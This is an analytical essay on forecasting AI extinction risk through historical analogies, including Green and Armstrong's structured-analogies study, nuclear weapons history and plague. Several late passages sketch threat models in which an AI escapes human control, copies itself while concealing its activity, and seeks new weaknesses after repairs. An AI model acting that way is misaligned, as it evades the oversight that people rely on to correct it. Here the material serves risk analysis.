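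Green and Armstrong (2004) tell this story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* to show what using analogies deliberately can add. Kahneman's colleague chose some past cases, checked that they resembled the new one, carried over what had happened in them, and adjusted for a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of the argument. Two things are alike in some known ways and one of them has a further feature, so the other plausibly, though never certainly, has it too.

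### Where each step can go wrong

People often choose one past case and stop looking. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the Welsh port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Two researchers pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong suspect that people usually search until they find an analogy that supports what they already expect.

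The description of the new case also affects which precedents people find. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to global warming, but they asked for cases similar to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". Someone who looks for past alarms will find different cases from someone who looks for past changes in the atmosphere. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed".

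Matching goes wrong when the similarities have little to do with the outcome. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the Sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might also have living creatures. But a planet can share all these features with Earth without having life. A shared feature supports the conclusion only if it helps to cause the outcome or is a reliable sign of it.

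Even a well-matched case shows only what happened once. If a past danger had a 30% chance of ending in disaster, it would probably still have ended well, and a forecaster who judged the new danger by that outcome alone would conclude that it was safe.

No rule determines how large the final adjustment should be. People can adjust too little and expect history to repeat itself, but they also adjust too much because they think their own case is special. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, cite a study in which more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or higher, although the survival rate for new businesses is as low as 33%.

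### Explanation, possibility and probability

Some analogies only explain how something might work. For example, people compare an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms. The comparison helps explain growth that feeds on itself, but it is not evidence that AI will grow that way.

One real case is enough to show that something is possible. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) describes how Francisco Pizarro took control of the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards. So a small force can sometimes take over a society of millions.

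To turn a historical analogy into a forecast, a forecaster has to estimate a probability, which requires knowing how often similar attempts failed. If 20 small expeditions attacked large empires and two succeeded, the success rate was 10%, but someone who had read only about the two successes might think that small forces usually win. The forecaster also needs a reason to think that the new case belongs with those 20.

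An analogy that falls short of a forecast can still help people decide what to investigate. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that a new drug made mice's tails curl into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that the drug might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. Nobody can run such tests to check a guess about human extinction.

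### A test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested whether analogies improve forecasts of how conflicts end. They wrote disguised descriptions of eight real disputes, including a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and gave three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others listed similar cases, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matched each case's result to one of the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one. One expert compared the takeover to a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3), so the outcome he matched to the bank takeover became his forecast.

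| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Experts who gave one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts who gave two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement on seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided judgement was right 73% of the time and structured analogies 57%. In 22 cases, experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

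In a companion paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), Green and Armstrong found that experts who relied on their own judgement did little better than novices. In a wider comparison of methods, people who acted out the roles of the two sides did better than both groups, with 62% of their forecasts correct.

These results come from only eight disputes. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to the methods at random, so the people who completed the longer questionnaire may have been more committed. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that listing several analogies beats relying on a hunch.

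Historical analogies are much weaker evidence about events without precedent. Strikes and takeovers happen often, yet experts asked for analogies could think of none in 44 of 141 cases. Forecasts were also more accurate when the analogies came from the experience of the experts or people close to them (49%) than when they came from other accounts (37%). Nobody has experienced human extinction or anything close to it. Goodwin and Wright think that structured analogies make the best use of a small number of suitable cases, but are unreliable when the available cases are out of date or include no extreme events.

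### How officials chose their analogies for Vietnam

In 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent combat troops to the South. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, asked whether the historical comparisons officials made at the time influenced these decisions or only helped justify them. He concluded that officials did reason with analogies, for instance to judge what was at stake and which options were likely to work.

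Three comparisons mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed anyway, which suggested that giving way to an aggressor was dangerous. In Korea, American troops saved the South from a communist invasion in 1950, but China joined the war when they advanced into the North. That suggested intervening and escalating gradually. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists defeated France, which suggested staying out.

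Officials gave much less weight to Dien Bien Phu than to the other two. According to notes on *Analogies at War*, Khong's psychological explanation is that people pick analogies for their surface similarities and then ignore evidence against them. Korea resembled Vietnam in that both were Asian countries divided between a communist North and an anti-communist South, but the French had fought the same opponent in Vietnam itself.

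Dien Bien Phu looks like the obvious analogy now that we know the United States lost, but it may have been less obvious at the time. Khong's study covers one set of decisions, so it can't show how often analogies mislead governments. It does show that having the right precedent available doesn't ensure that officials will rely on it, because they knew about the French defeat and still preferred other comparisons.

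### Every human precedent has survivors

If experts applied Green and Armstrong's rule to a technology that might end humanity, they would list the most similar disasters in human history, rate how similar each one is, and forecast the outcome of the closest. Humanity survived all of those disasters, so the experts would forecast survival, however dangerous the technology was and however carefully they worked.

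Past conquests never caused human extinction, but that is reassuring only if they could have. Pizarro's could not have, because the conquerors were human and wanted people to rule. Humanity's survival of every past conquest is therefore no evidence about whether it would survive an AI that had no need of people. This problem differs from the anthropic shadow, which concerns whether survival distorts estimates of how often disasters happen.

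Extinction is common outside human history, so a forecaster can look for precedents there. Miller's include native species that died out after people brought rats to remote islands or brown tree snakes to Guam. But birds, unlike people, can't study a new predator, warn other islands about it or organise a defence. The forecaster therefore has to choose between precedents that involve people and ones that end in extinction.

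The problem would be smaller if the technology threatened only a survivable disaster. Experts could at least find cases with a similar outcome, such as wars and epidemics that killed a large share of a region's population. A disaster that killed billions would still have no full precedent, and Goodwin and Wright note that past cases tend to omit very rare events of any kind. But survivors could add the disaster to the set of past cases, which nobody could do after extinction.

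Analogies are still useful for forecasting earlier steps, such as whether governments act on a warning or a company keeps control of its product. To estimate how likely those steps are to lead to extinction, a forecaster needs a theory of what the technology could do.

### The dispute over precedents for AI

Miller, an economist, pairs thirteen risks of superintelligence with past events in which he sees the same pattern. To show how hard it could be to switch off a dangerous system, he uses the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs almost all large-scale traffic between internet networks. Its designers gave it no built-in security in 1989, but nobody can now turn it off and replace it without halting the internet. He wants to show that worries about superintelligence extend familiar patterns, and his cases are useful for that. They illustrate possible mechanisms, but they don't show how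 often a pattern leads to serious harm, because he looked for cases in which it did. Miller seems to have accepted this criticism in a comment, agreeing that examples of successful defences would have made the article stronger.

Miller's selection of disasters leaves out the dangers that people contained, which makes a new danger look worse. The historical record also can't include human extinction, because people had to survive to write it, and this makes a new danger look less serious. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

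Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, thinks most analogies in the debate persuade people without giving them evidence. One example compares training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison isn't to a golden retriever. He accepts that the analogy shows AI could turn against its makers, but not that it shows this is likely. He would prefer arguments based on detailed models of AI. He expects companies to shape AI systems to fill human roles and the systems to share many human concepts, which he calls a fairly simple extension of existing trends.

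A reader replied that this is no more rigorous, because nobody has a detailed theory of how future AI systems will behave. Calling one expectation an extension of trends therefore also depends on informal comparison, only less openly. This is a fair criticism of Barnett's own picture, but it doesn't defend the chimpanzee analogy, which gives no support to a probability because its author could have chosen a friendlier animal.

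A 2026 essay on a forum for effective altruists criticizes the opposite habit, rejecting every historical comparison because AI is different. Someone might argue that people have controlled slaves for thousands of years and could control AI too. The usual answer is that slaves had human goals and limited power, and a superintelligence would have neither. The essay objects that this answer comes from an idea of what intelligence implies, not from observation. People who reason this way can always imagine a system powerful enough to escape the comparison, so no evidence from history or from present AI could change their minds. The essay argues that this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can give risk estimates as far apart as 1% and 50%.

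The objection works against anyone who never says which difference matters, but some differences plainly do. If slaveholders kept control partly because the people they enslaved were no more capable than they were, slavery is a weak comparison for an AI system far more capable than the people controlling it. One commenter similarly argued that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but not to whether it could do all mental work, because none of them had such a direct way to do it.

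Present evidence can also help test the claim that AI is different. The essay's author saw no sign that current systems were improving themselves. In September 2026, however, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei heads an AI company and is not a neutral observer, but researchers can check his claim.

Some forecasters have tried to make the comparisons more systematic. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, while admitting that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. According to guidance on Metaculus, imperfect comparisons are better than none, provided that the resulting forecast is highly uncertain. That advice is sensible for the early steps towards extinction, where the comparisons provide some information, but they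 provide almost none about the final step.

### What the 2023 statement compared

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the best-known comparison of AI with older dangers, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside" other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

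The sentence compares priorities rather than probabilities, so someone could sign it while believing that AI was much less likely than nuclear war to cause a disaster. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and a 10% chance of killing 800 million both mean 80 million expected deaths. The sentence also does not imply that pandemics or nuclear war could cause extinction. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement of its release, says the organisers hoped to open up discussion of the risk and make it a more acceptable subject, and does not present the sentence as a forecast.

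The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". A reader could easily take that to mean that the two risks are equally large, which the signatories had not said. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same effort. His analogy is about how people respond to a danger, and it supports a forecast of similar success only if the conditions that made nuclear cooperation possible also hold for AI.

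## The analogy with nuclear weapons

People were making forecasts about atomic energy long before 1945, and since then they have feared that nuclear weapons could end humanity. No other technology that might cause extinction has such a long forecasting record. The record shows what people foresaw, what they missed, and often whether the threat of extinction contributed to their mistakes.

### Wells, Rutherford and Szilard

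The novelist H. G. Wells described atomic bombs more than 30 years before anyone built one. *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914) imagines a world war in 1956 in which countries drop these bombs on each other and then form a world government. In its first chapter, a scientist discovers in 1933 how to release the energy inside atoms, but people make little practical use of it for another twenty years. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954. Such a close match must be partly luck, since nothing known in 1913 pointed to those years. The first real atomic bombs were dropped in 1945, 11 years before the war in the novel.

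Wells based the story on real science and acknowledged a large debt to a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. In a 1921 preface, he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that his misses far outnumbered his hits. He was too hopeful about how people would respond: the leaders in his novel come to their senses after the disaster and unite, but the leaders of his own time had just fought a world war and produced what he called a "poor little League".

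*The Times* reported on 12 September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had said anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends the remark as reasonable in context, because Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, a hopelessly inefficient way to produce energy. The post also describes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford was hiding his real opinion because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise reports that he feared people would release atomic energy before they had learned to live in peace.

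Szilard read about the speech and had his idea that day or soon afterwards, while crossing a London street. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter the nucleus of an atom easily. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reactions could double in number at every step and release an enormous amount of energy. He applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the British authorities to keep it secret.

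On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Szilard's patent described neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he hoped. His main example passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium without increasing their number, and it relied on a double neutron that nobody had found. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the scheme. Someone who had studied the patents replied that Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920, so Szilard was no crank. That is a fair defence of Szilard, but it would not have helped a forecaster judge whether the scheme would work.

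Atomic weapons were therefore hard to forecast in 1935, because Rutherford's dismissal was in the newspapers while Szilard's patent stayed secret until 1949. Fear of a weapon had hidden Szilard's good forecast and may have distorted Rutherford's. But this didn't require a threat of extinction. Szilard was worried about Nazi Germany, and governments keep ordinary weapons secret too.

### From fission to the bomb in under seven years

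The missing discovery came in December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, explains that physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction before Hahn's discovery. After the news became public in January 1939, three other physicists independently thought of the possibility within about a week.

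Many physicists hoped that fission would release too few neutrons for a bomb, as one of them recalled in Physics Today (1978). In April 1939 a French team published measurements showing that it released enough. The United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years after Hahn discovered fission.

A forecaster in 1935 could reasonably have given a low probability to an atomic bomb within ten years, but that forecast would have scored badly. Ord concludes that strong dismissals by prominent experts are weaker evidence than people think. Rutherford's case supports this conclusion, but nobody has counted how often such dismissals turn out to be right.

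Once physicists understood fission, they learned to estimate a bomb's effects fairly well, though their first estimates were poor. In May 1939, a French physicist estimated that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium. Nine months later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, put the amount at "a pound or two" of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. The table compares a British government committee's July 1941 estimates, as Ord reports them, with what happened.

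| Quantity | Estimate in 1941 | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | 10 kg | About 50 kg, more than twice the minimum needed |
| Explosive power, in tons of TNT | 3,600 | About 13,000 |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |

The committee was wrong about the physics by a factor of about four or five, and it underestimated the cost by a factor of 40 to 70. Others overestimated the scale of the work. In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr said that making a bomb would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory", but the project employed only about 0.2% of American workers at its peak.

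Szilard's foresight gave him less influence than he had hoped. According to *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace, who studied his work for MIRI, credited him with predicting that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could be critical in the conflict with Germany. But his patent neither kept the technology secret for long nor alerted the military. His campaign to stop physicists publishing their results probably slowed Germany's programme, but that programme was far behind for other reasons. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb, and Roosevelt set up a committee. Grace found little sign that the committee caused the American programme to accelerate later.

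Ord gives Szilard more credit, partly because he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly rejected graphite and came to depend on heavy water, a scarce material whose only supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Ord also notes that Soviet scientists did publish accurate measurements of graphite, and the Germans apparently never noticed.

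### What forecasters got wrong after 1945

Forecasts of how fast nuclear weapons would spread have been both too slow and too fast. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. Many people then expected the bomb to spread rapidly to other countries. According to a 1954 article in The Spectator, atomic scientists knew after Hiroshima that other countries would have the bomb before long. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

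In a 1960 speech published as *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow warned that unless countries agreed to limit nuclear weapons, China and several others would have them within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty. China did test a bomb within six years, but the next new country to test one was India in 1974, and no bomb exploded in war or by accident.

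Warnings like Snow's and Kennedy's may have helped to bring about agreements such as the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons throughout the ten years, so the danger Snow described hardly went away. His mistake was to claim certainty. If he had given a more modest probability, a decade without the disaster he predicted would have been only weak evidence against it.

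Optimists made bad forecasts too. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter".

The most serious omission was a possible cause of extinction, smoke from burning cities. In 1955 Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, but they had radioactive fallout in mind. Scientists did not seriously discuss the smoke until 1982 and 1983. A team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan then calculated that it could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". By that time the two superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads.

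For nearly four decades, forecasters had a plausible worry about extinction but missed smoke, the cause that now gets most attention. Proof in 1960 that fallout could not kill everyone would not have ruled out extinction from nuclear war. Forecasters would have missed the smoke even if it threatened only a survivable famine, so the threat of extinction does not explain the oversight.

### What near misses can show

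During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

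People disagree about how close either incident came to war. Accounts of what happened in the submarine differ, and firing one torpedo at sea might not have started a full-scale war. In 1983 Petrov's superiors could have waited for ground radar, which would have found no missiles. Some people see these cases as evidence that the world survived by luck, while others think the two men did what safeguards are supposed to do.

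Counting near misses can't settle this, because the risk also depends on how likely each was to end in war. Suppose there have been ten, all independent and equally dangerous.

| Chance that each near miss leads to war | Chance that ten pass without war | Chance of war in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 35% | 65% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% |

If there have been ten near misses and no war, it is very unlikely that each had a 50% chance of causing one. But the same record favours 1% over 10% by only about 2.6 to 1, and those two figures give very different forecasts for the next ten near misses. The count is also unreliable. Governments kept both incidents secret for years and may still be hiding others, while writers tend to retell the most alarming ones.

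Near misses are better evidence about how a war could start. A planner in 1962 who thought that only a national leader could start a nuclear war might have changed her mind if she had known about the submarine. Near misses also add detail to the record of years without nuclear war, from which Laplace's rule gave a risk of about 1% a year. Most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them, so observation selection effects matter little here, and a near miss with nuclear war was not necessarily a near miss with extinction.

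### Could a full-scale war kill everyone?

Nuclear winter depends on several steps. Bombs would have to set cities on fire, the fires would have to lift soot above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out, and the soot would have to stay there long enough to ruin several harvests. Survivors would then have to run out of food.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion, mostly through famine. They assumed that countries would stop trading food. Even in their worst case some people survived, and Australia and New Zealand were among the places best able to feed themselves. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found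 that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. Critics, including Robock, replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little to burn.

The Wall Street Journal opinion article *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) claims that nuclear winter would destroy civilisation "beyond repair within months or years". That would be an existential catastrophe even if millions of people survived. Ord calls extinction through nuclear winter a "live possibility", but acknowledges that nobody knows how severe or prolonged the cooling would be. Nuclear specialists in the XPT thought extinction much less likely than a catastrophe. On present evidence, a full-scale war could kill most of humanity, but killing everyone would require further disasters that nobody has modelled well.

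The uncertainty extends beyond soot. For *Nuclear winter* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked specialists, among other things, whether any nuclear war is small enough to avoid a nuclear winter, given that even a limited one might escalate. It also asked whether research on limited wars makes leaders more likely to use nuclear weapons. If it does, a reassuring forecast could increase the risk.

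Scientists can test parts of the theory of nuclear winter without a war. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and lifted it further, as the models predict. But scientists can't observe how eight billion people would cope with several failed harvests, whether or not the famine could kill everyone. The threat of extinction adds a difficulty, because the forecast then also depends on what would happen to the last few isolated groups.

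### Lessons that do not need a close match

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the early development of the bomb, international security, treaties and institutions, and safety rules within countries. Hatz found that many uses of the analogy don't depend on a close similarity between the two technologies, which critics often say are too different to compare.

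Some works apply concepts from nuclear strategy to AI. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that an attack would lead to its own destruction. One proposal adapts this idea, suggesting that countries might not seek dominance through superintelligence if rivals could sabotage their projects. Other works examine nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals are unlikely to accept a plan that makes one country's lead permanent. The Baruch Plan also shows that governments once seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology, which makes similar proposals for AI seem less outlandish.

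Hatz makes a good case that these comparisons are useful for designing policy, but they don't provide a probability, which would require a closer match. She also notes other researchers' warning that nuclear history is a single case. Her review can't show how often the analogy is helpful, because she included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. People who considered the comparison and abandoned it would not appear.

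### Four differences and the errors they cause

Nuclear weapons have one main purpose, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to the level needed for a bomb, so other countries know what to watch for. AI has no such dividing line, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A forecaster who relies on the nuclear record will therefore expect governments to control AI more easily than they probably can, and so underestimate the risk. But she will exaggerate the danger if she thinks of each new system as another warhead, because most uses of AI are harmless.

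The two technologies also differ in who would cause the disaster. A nuclear war starts when people launch weapons, even if a false alarm prompts them. Arkhipov and Petrov could refuse to act, and leaders hold back partly because they want to live. With AI, one worry is that a system will do serious harm that nobody ordered. The years without nuclear war are weak evidence about that danger, so a forecast based on them would underestimate the risk if AI systems can escape human control. But nuclear arsenals can already kill hundreds of millions of people within hours, while an AI system would first have to acquire comparable power. A forecaster who overlooks this step will overestimate the risk.

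Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and difficult to move unnoticed, whereas software is easy to copy. It took 19 years for the first five countries to test a bomb, and a forecaster who assumed the same pace for dangerous AI would probably greatly underestimate how fast it would spread. Klyman and Piliero note that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments only two, and that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model once they have a copy. They do see an important similarity in that training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed therefore want governments to track chips as they track uranium, though chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.

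The bomb did not stay secret for long, even though its materials were scarce. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages about the American and British work, which probably saved their country a year or two. Ord infers that important ideas about AI would leak within about two months to two years, leaving the leading team little time to work on safety at the end. He concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully. But the lesson may apply even more strongly to AI, because a spy who stole the plans for a bomb still needed uranium, while someone who copies a finished AI model already has the product.

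Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much people know about the harm. The bombings of August 1945 proved that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but experts still disagree about whether AI could kill large numbers of people. A forecaster who treats the harm from AI as equally certain will probably make her estimate too high and her range too narrow. The analogy could also make her too optimistic about the political response, because governments discussed international control of atomic energy after seeing two ruined cities, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. The difference is smaller for extinction, because scientists also disagree about whether nuclear weapons could cause it.

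All four differences would also distort a forecast of an AI disaster that humanity could survive, because they come from comparing two dissimilar technologies. Most of them would remain even if the worst possible outcome were mild.

### Nuclear war or nuclear winter?

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Today's AI Threat*, the security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack criticise the 2023 statement on extinction and similar warnings for comparing AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. They argue that the harms of AI in early 2024, such as disinformation and political polarisation, were more like a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking led to some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race.

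Their comparison points to a real bias. A forecaster who pictures an attack will ask when it will happen and may give too little weight to harm that builds up gradually. Nuclear history also supports their emphasis on indirect effects, since scientists took almost four decades to notice that smoke from a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter. But a nuclear winter would follow a sudden war and might kill billions of people, so it is a strange model for disinformation. The article was also about the AI of its time. It gives forecasters good reason to look for slow and indirect harms, but little reason to rule out sudden harm from more capable systems.

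## The analogy with plague

People draw two opposite lessons from plague. Some cite the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the 14th century, to show that society can survive an enormous loss. Others point out how fast an infection can spread before anyone controls it, and compare AI to an engineered virus.

### How many people the Black Death killed

Plague is a bacterial disease that fleas carry between rats and people. It reached Sicily by ship in October 1347. Over the next five years it killed 30–50% of the people in Europe and the Middle East, according to a review by three economists quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022). The same economists put the European figure at 40% in *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020). Some historians think it was higher. John Aberth estimates 51–58%, and Ole Benedictow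 raised his estimate from 60% to 65% in 2021, as Zimmer (2022) reported in the *New York Times*.

The estimates differ because hardly anyone counted the dead. Saloni Dattani, writing for Asimov Press in 2024, explains how historians work around this. English dioceses recorded when a new priest took over a parish, and those records suggest that 40–73% of priests died. But some priests may have fled rather than died, and priests were older than most people and visited many families. In the Tuscan town of San Gimignano, tax lists from 1332 and 1350 imply that 52–60% of the population died, assuming the population was stable until the plague arrived.

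In *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* (2022), Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues used pollen from lakes and wetlands instead of written records. If half of all farm workers had died, people would have abandoned many fields, and the mud from those years would contain less cereal pollen. The team compared pollen from the centuries before and after the plague at 261 sites in 19 countries. Only seven of the 21 regions showed a catastrophic change, and in places such as Ireland and central Spain farming expanded.

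Aberth doubts that whole regions could have escaped the plague, and suggests that immigrants replaced the dead. Izdebski replies that the documented migration was too small, and asks where the immigrants could have come from if half the population had died everywhere. The pollen data make a uniform loss of 50% hard to defend, but they can't provide a new total for the deaths. Izdebski's team also had too little data to include central and northern England. The plague most likely killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, though nobody has ruled out 60%.

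### What Europe's recovery implies

European cities regained their pre-Black Death populations within two centuries on average, according to Jedwab and colleagues. Wages rose because workers became scarce, but Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) found in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* that the rise lasted only in some parts of Europe. Plague also kept returning, and the historian Joris Roosen found that some later outbreaks in the Belgian province of Hainaut raised inheritance-tax payments at least as much as the Black Death had.

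With deaths in Asia and the Middle East included, the Black Death probably killed more than 10% of the roughly 400 million people then alive, enough to count as a catastrophe in the XPT but very far from extinction. Reducing today's eight billion people to 5,000, the XPT's threshold for extinction, would take about 21 disasters in a row that each killed half of the people alive, with no births in between. This is a good reason to think that a disease like medieval plague would leave survivors, but it is not evidence about a danger that would keep killing until nobody was left.

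The Black Death also missed some places, which historians believe include Iceland, Finland and the settlements in Greenland. The cities that recovered did so partly because people moved to them for their good land and trade routes. If every region lost half its people at once, there would be no unharmed region to send settlers or food.

That would probably slow the recovery of civilisation more than it would raise the risk of extinction, because a large enough group can recover without outsiders if it can feed itself. Most medieval Europeans lived in the countryside and grew food. A modern city depends on electricity, fuel and distant farms, which could all fail if too many workers died. But modern survivors would know what germs are and how to make antibiotics. The Black Death is therefore a poor guide to how long a global recovery would take, which could be longer or shorter than Europe's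 recovery from the plague.

### When conquest follows disease

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, during the Spanish conquest. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists estimates of 5–8 million deaths in that epidemic, 5–15 million in another that began in 1545, and 2–2.5 million in a third from 1576. Many scholars think the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by 80–95% in the first 100 to 150 years after Columbus arrived. The percentage is uncertain because estimates of the 1492 population differ several-fold.

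The people of the Americas died in such large numbers partly because they had no immunity to these diseases. Colonists also seized land, enslaved people and forced others to work in mines or live in crowded settlements, so the survivors of one epidemic were often hungry and exhausted when the next arrived. Mexicans who survived smallpox had to work for their conquerors, whereas European peasants who survived the Black Death could demand higher wages.

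Tens of millions of Indigenous people live in the Americas today, but some peoples disappeared and many others permanently lost their land and independence. A forecaster will expect recovery if she uses the Black Death as her precedent and lasting harm if she uses the Americas. The Americas are the closer comparison for an AI that releases a disease and then fights the survivors.

### AI as an engineered virus

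Carlsmith has compared AI to an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain once it gets out. A virus copies itself, and a sufficiently capable AI system might copy its own files. If every copy can make more copies, the number grows exponentially. For example, if infections double every four days, officials who discover an outbreak 20 days late face 32 times as many cases. An AI system that concealed its activity could similarly make many more copies before anyone discovered it.

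Exponential growth makes the final size of an outbreak hard to forecast, whether or not the disease kills anyone. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that a pandemic's growth rate can vary within fairly narrow limits while its death toll varies enormously. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and grows by 12% a day, but a forecaster assumes 10%. After 100 days she expects about 14,000 cases, but there are about 84,000.

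Viruses can evolve resistance to a drug, but they can't learn about a quarantine and plan a way around it. A capable AI might, so comparing AI to a plague could make a forecaster underestimate the danger. The comparison could also make her overestimate it, because an advanced AI can run only on powerful computers, which people can switch off. People can also fix a security flaw on millions of machines within days, much faster than they can vaccinate a population.

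People who recover from an infection often become immune, which slows an outbreak. If each patient infects three others when nobody is immune, each will infect only one on average once two-thirds of people are immune. People who survived an attack by an AI could repair the weakness it had used, but the AI could look for another.

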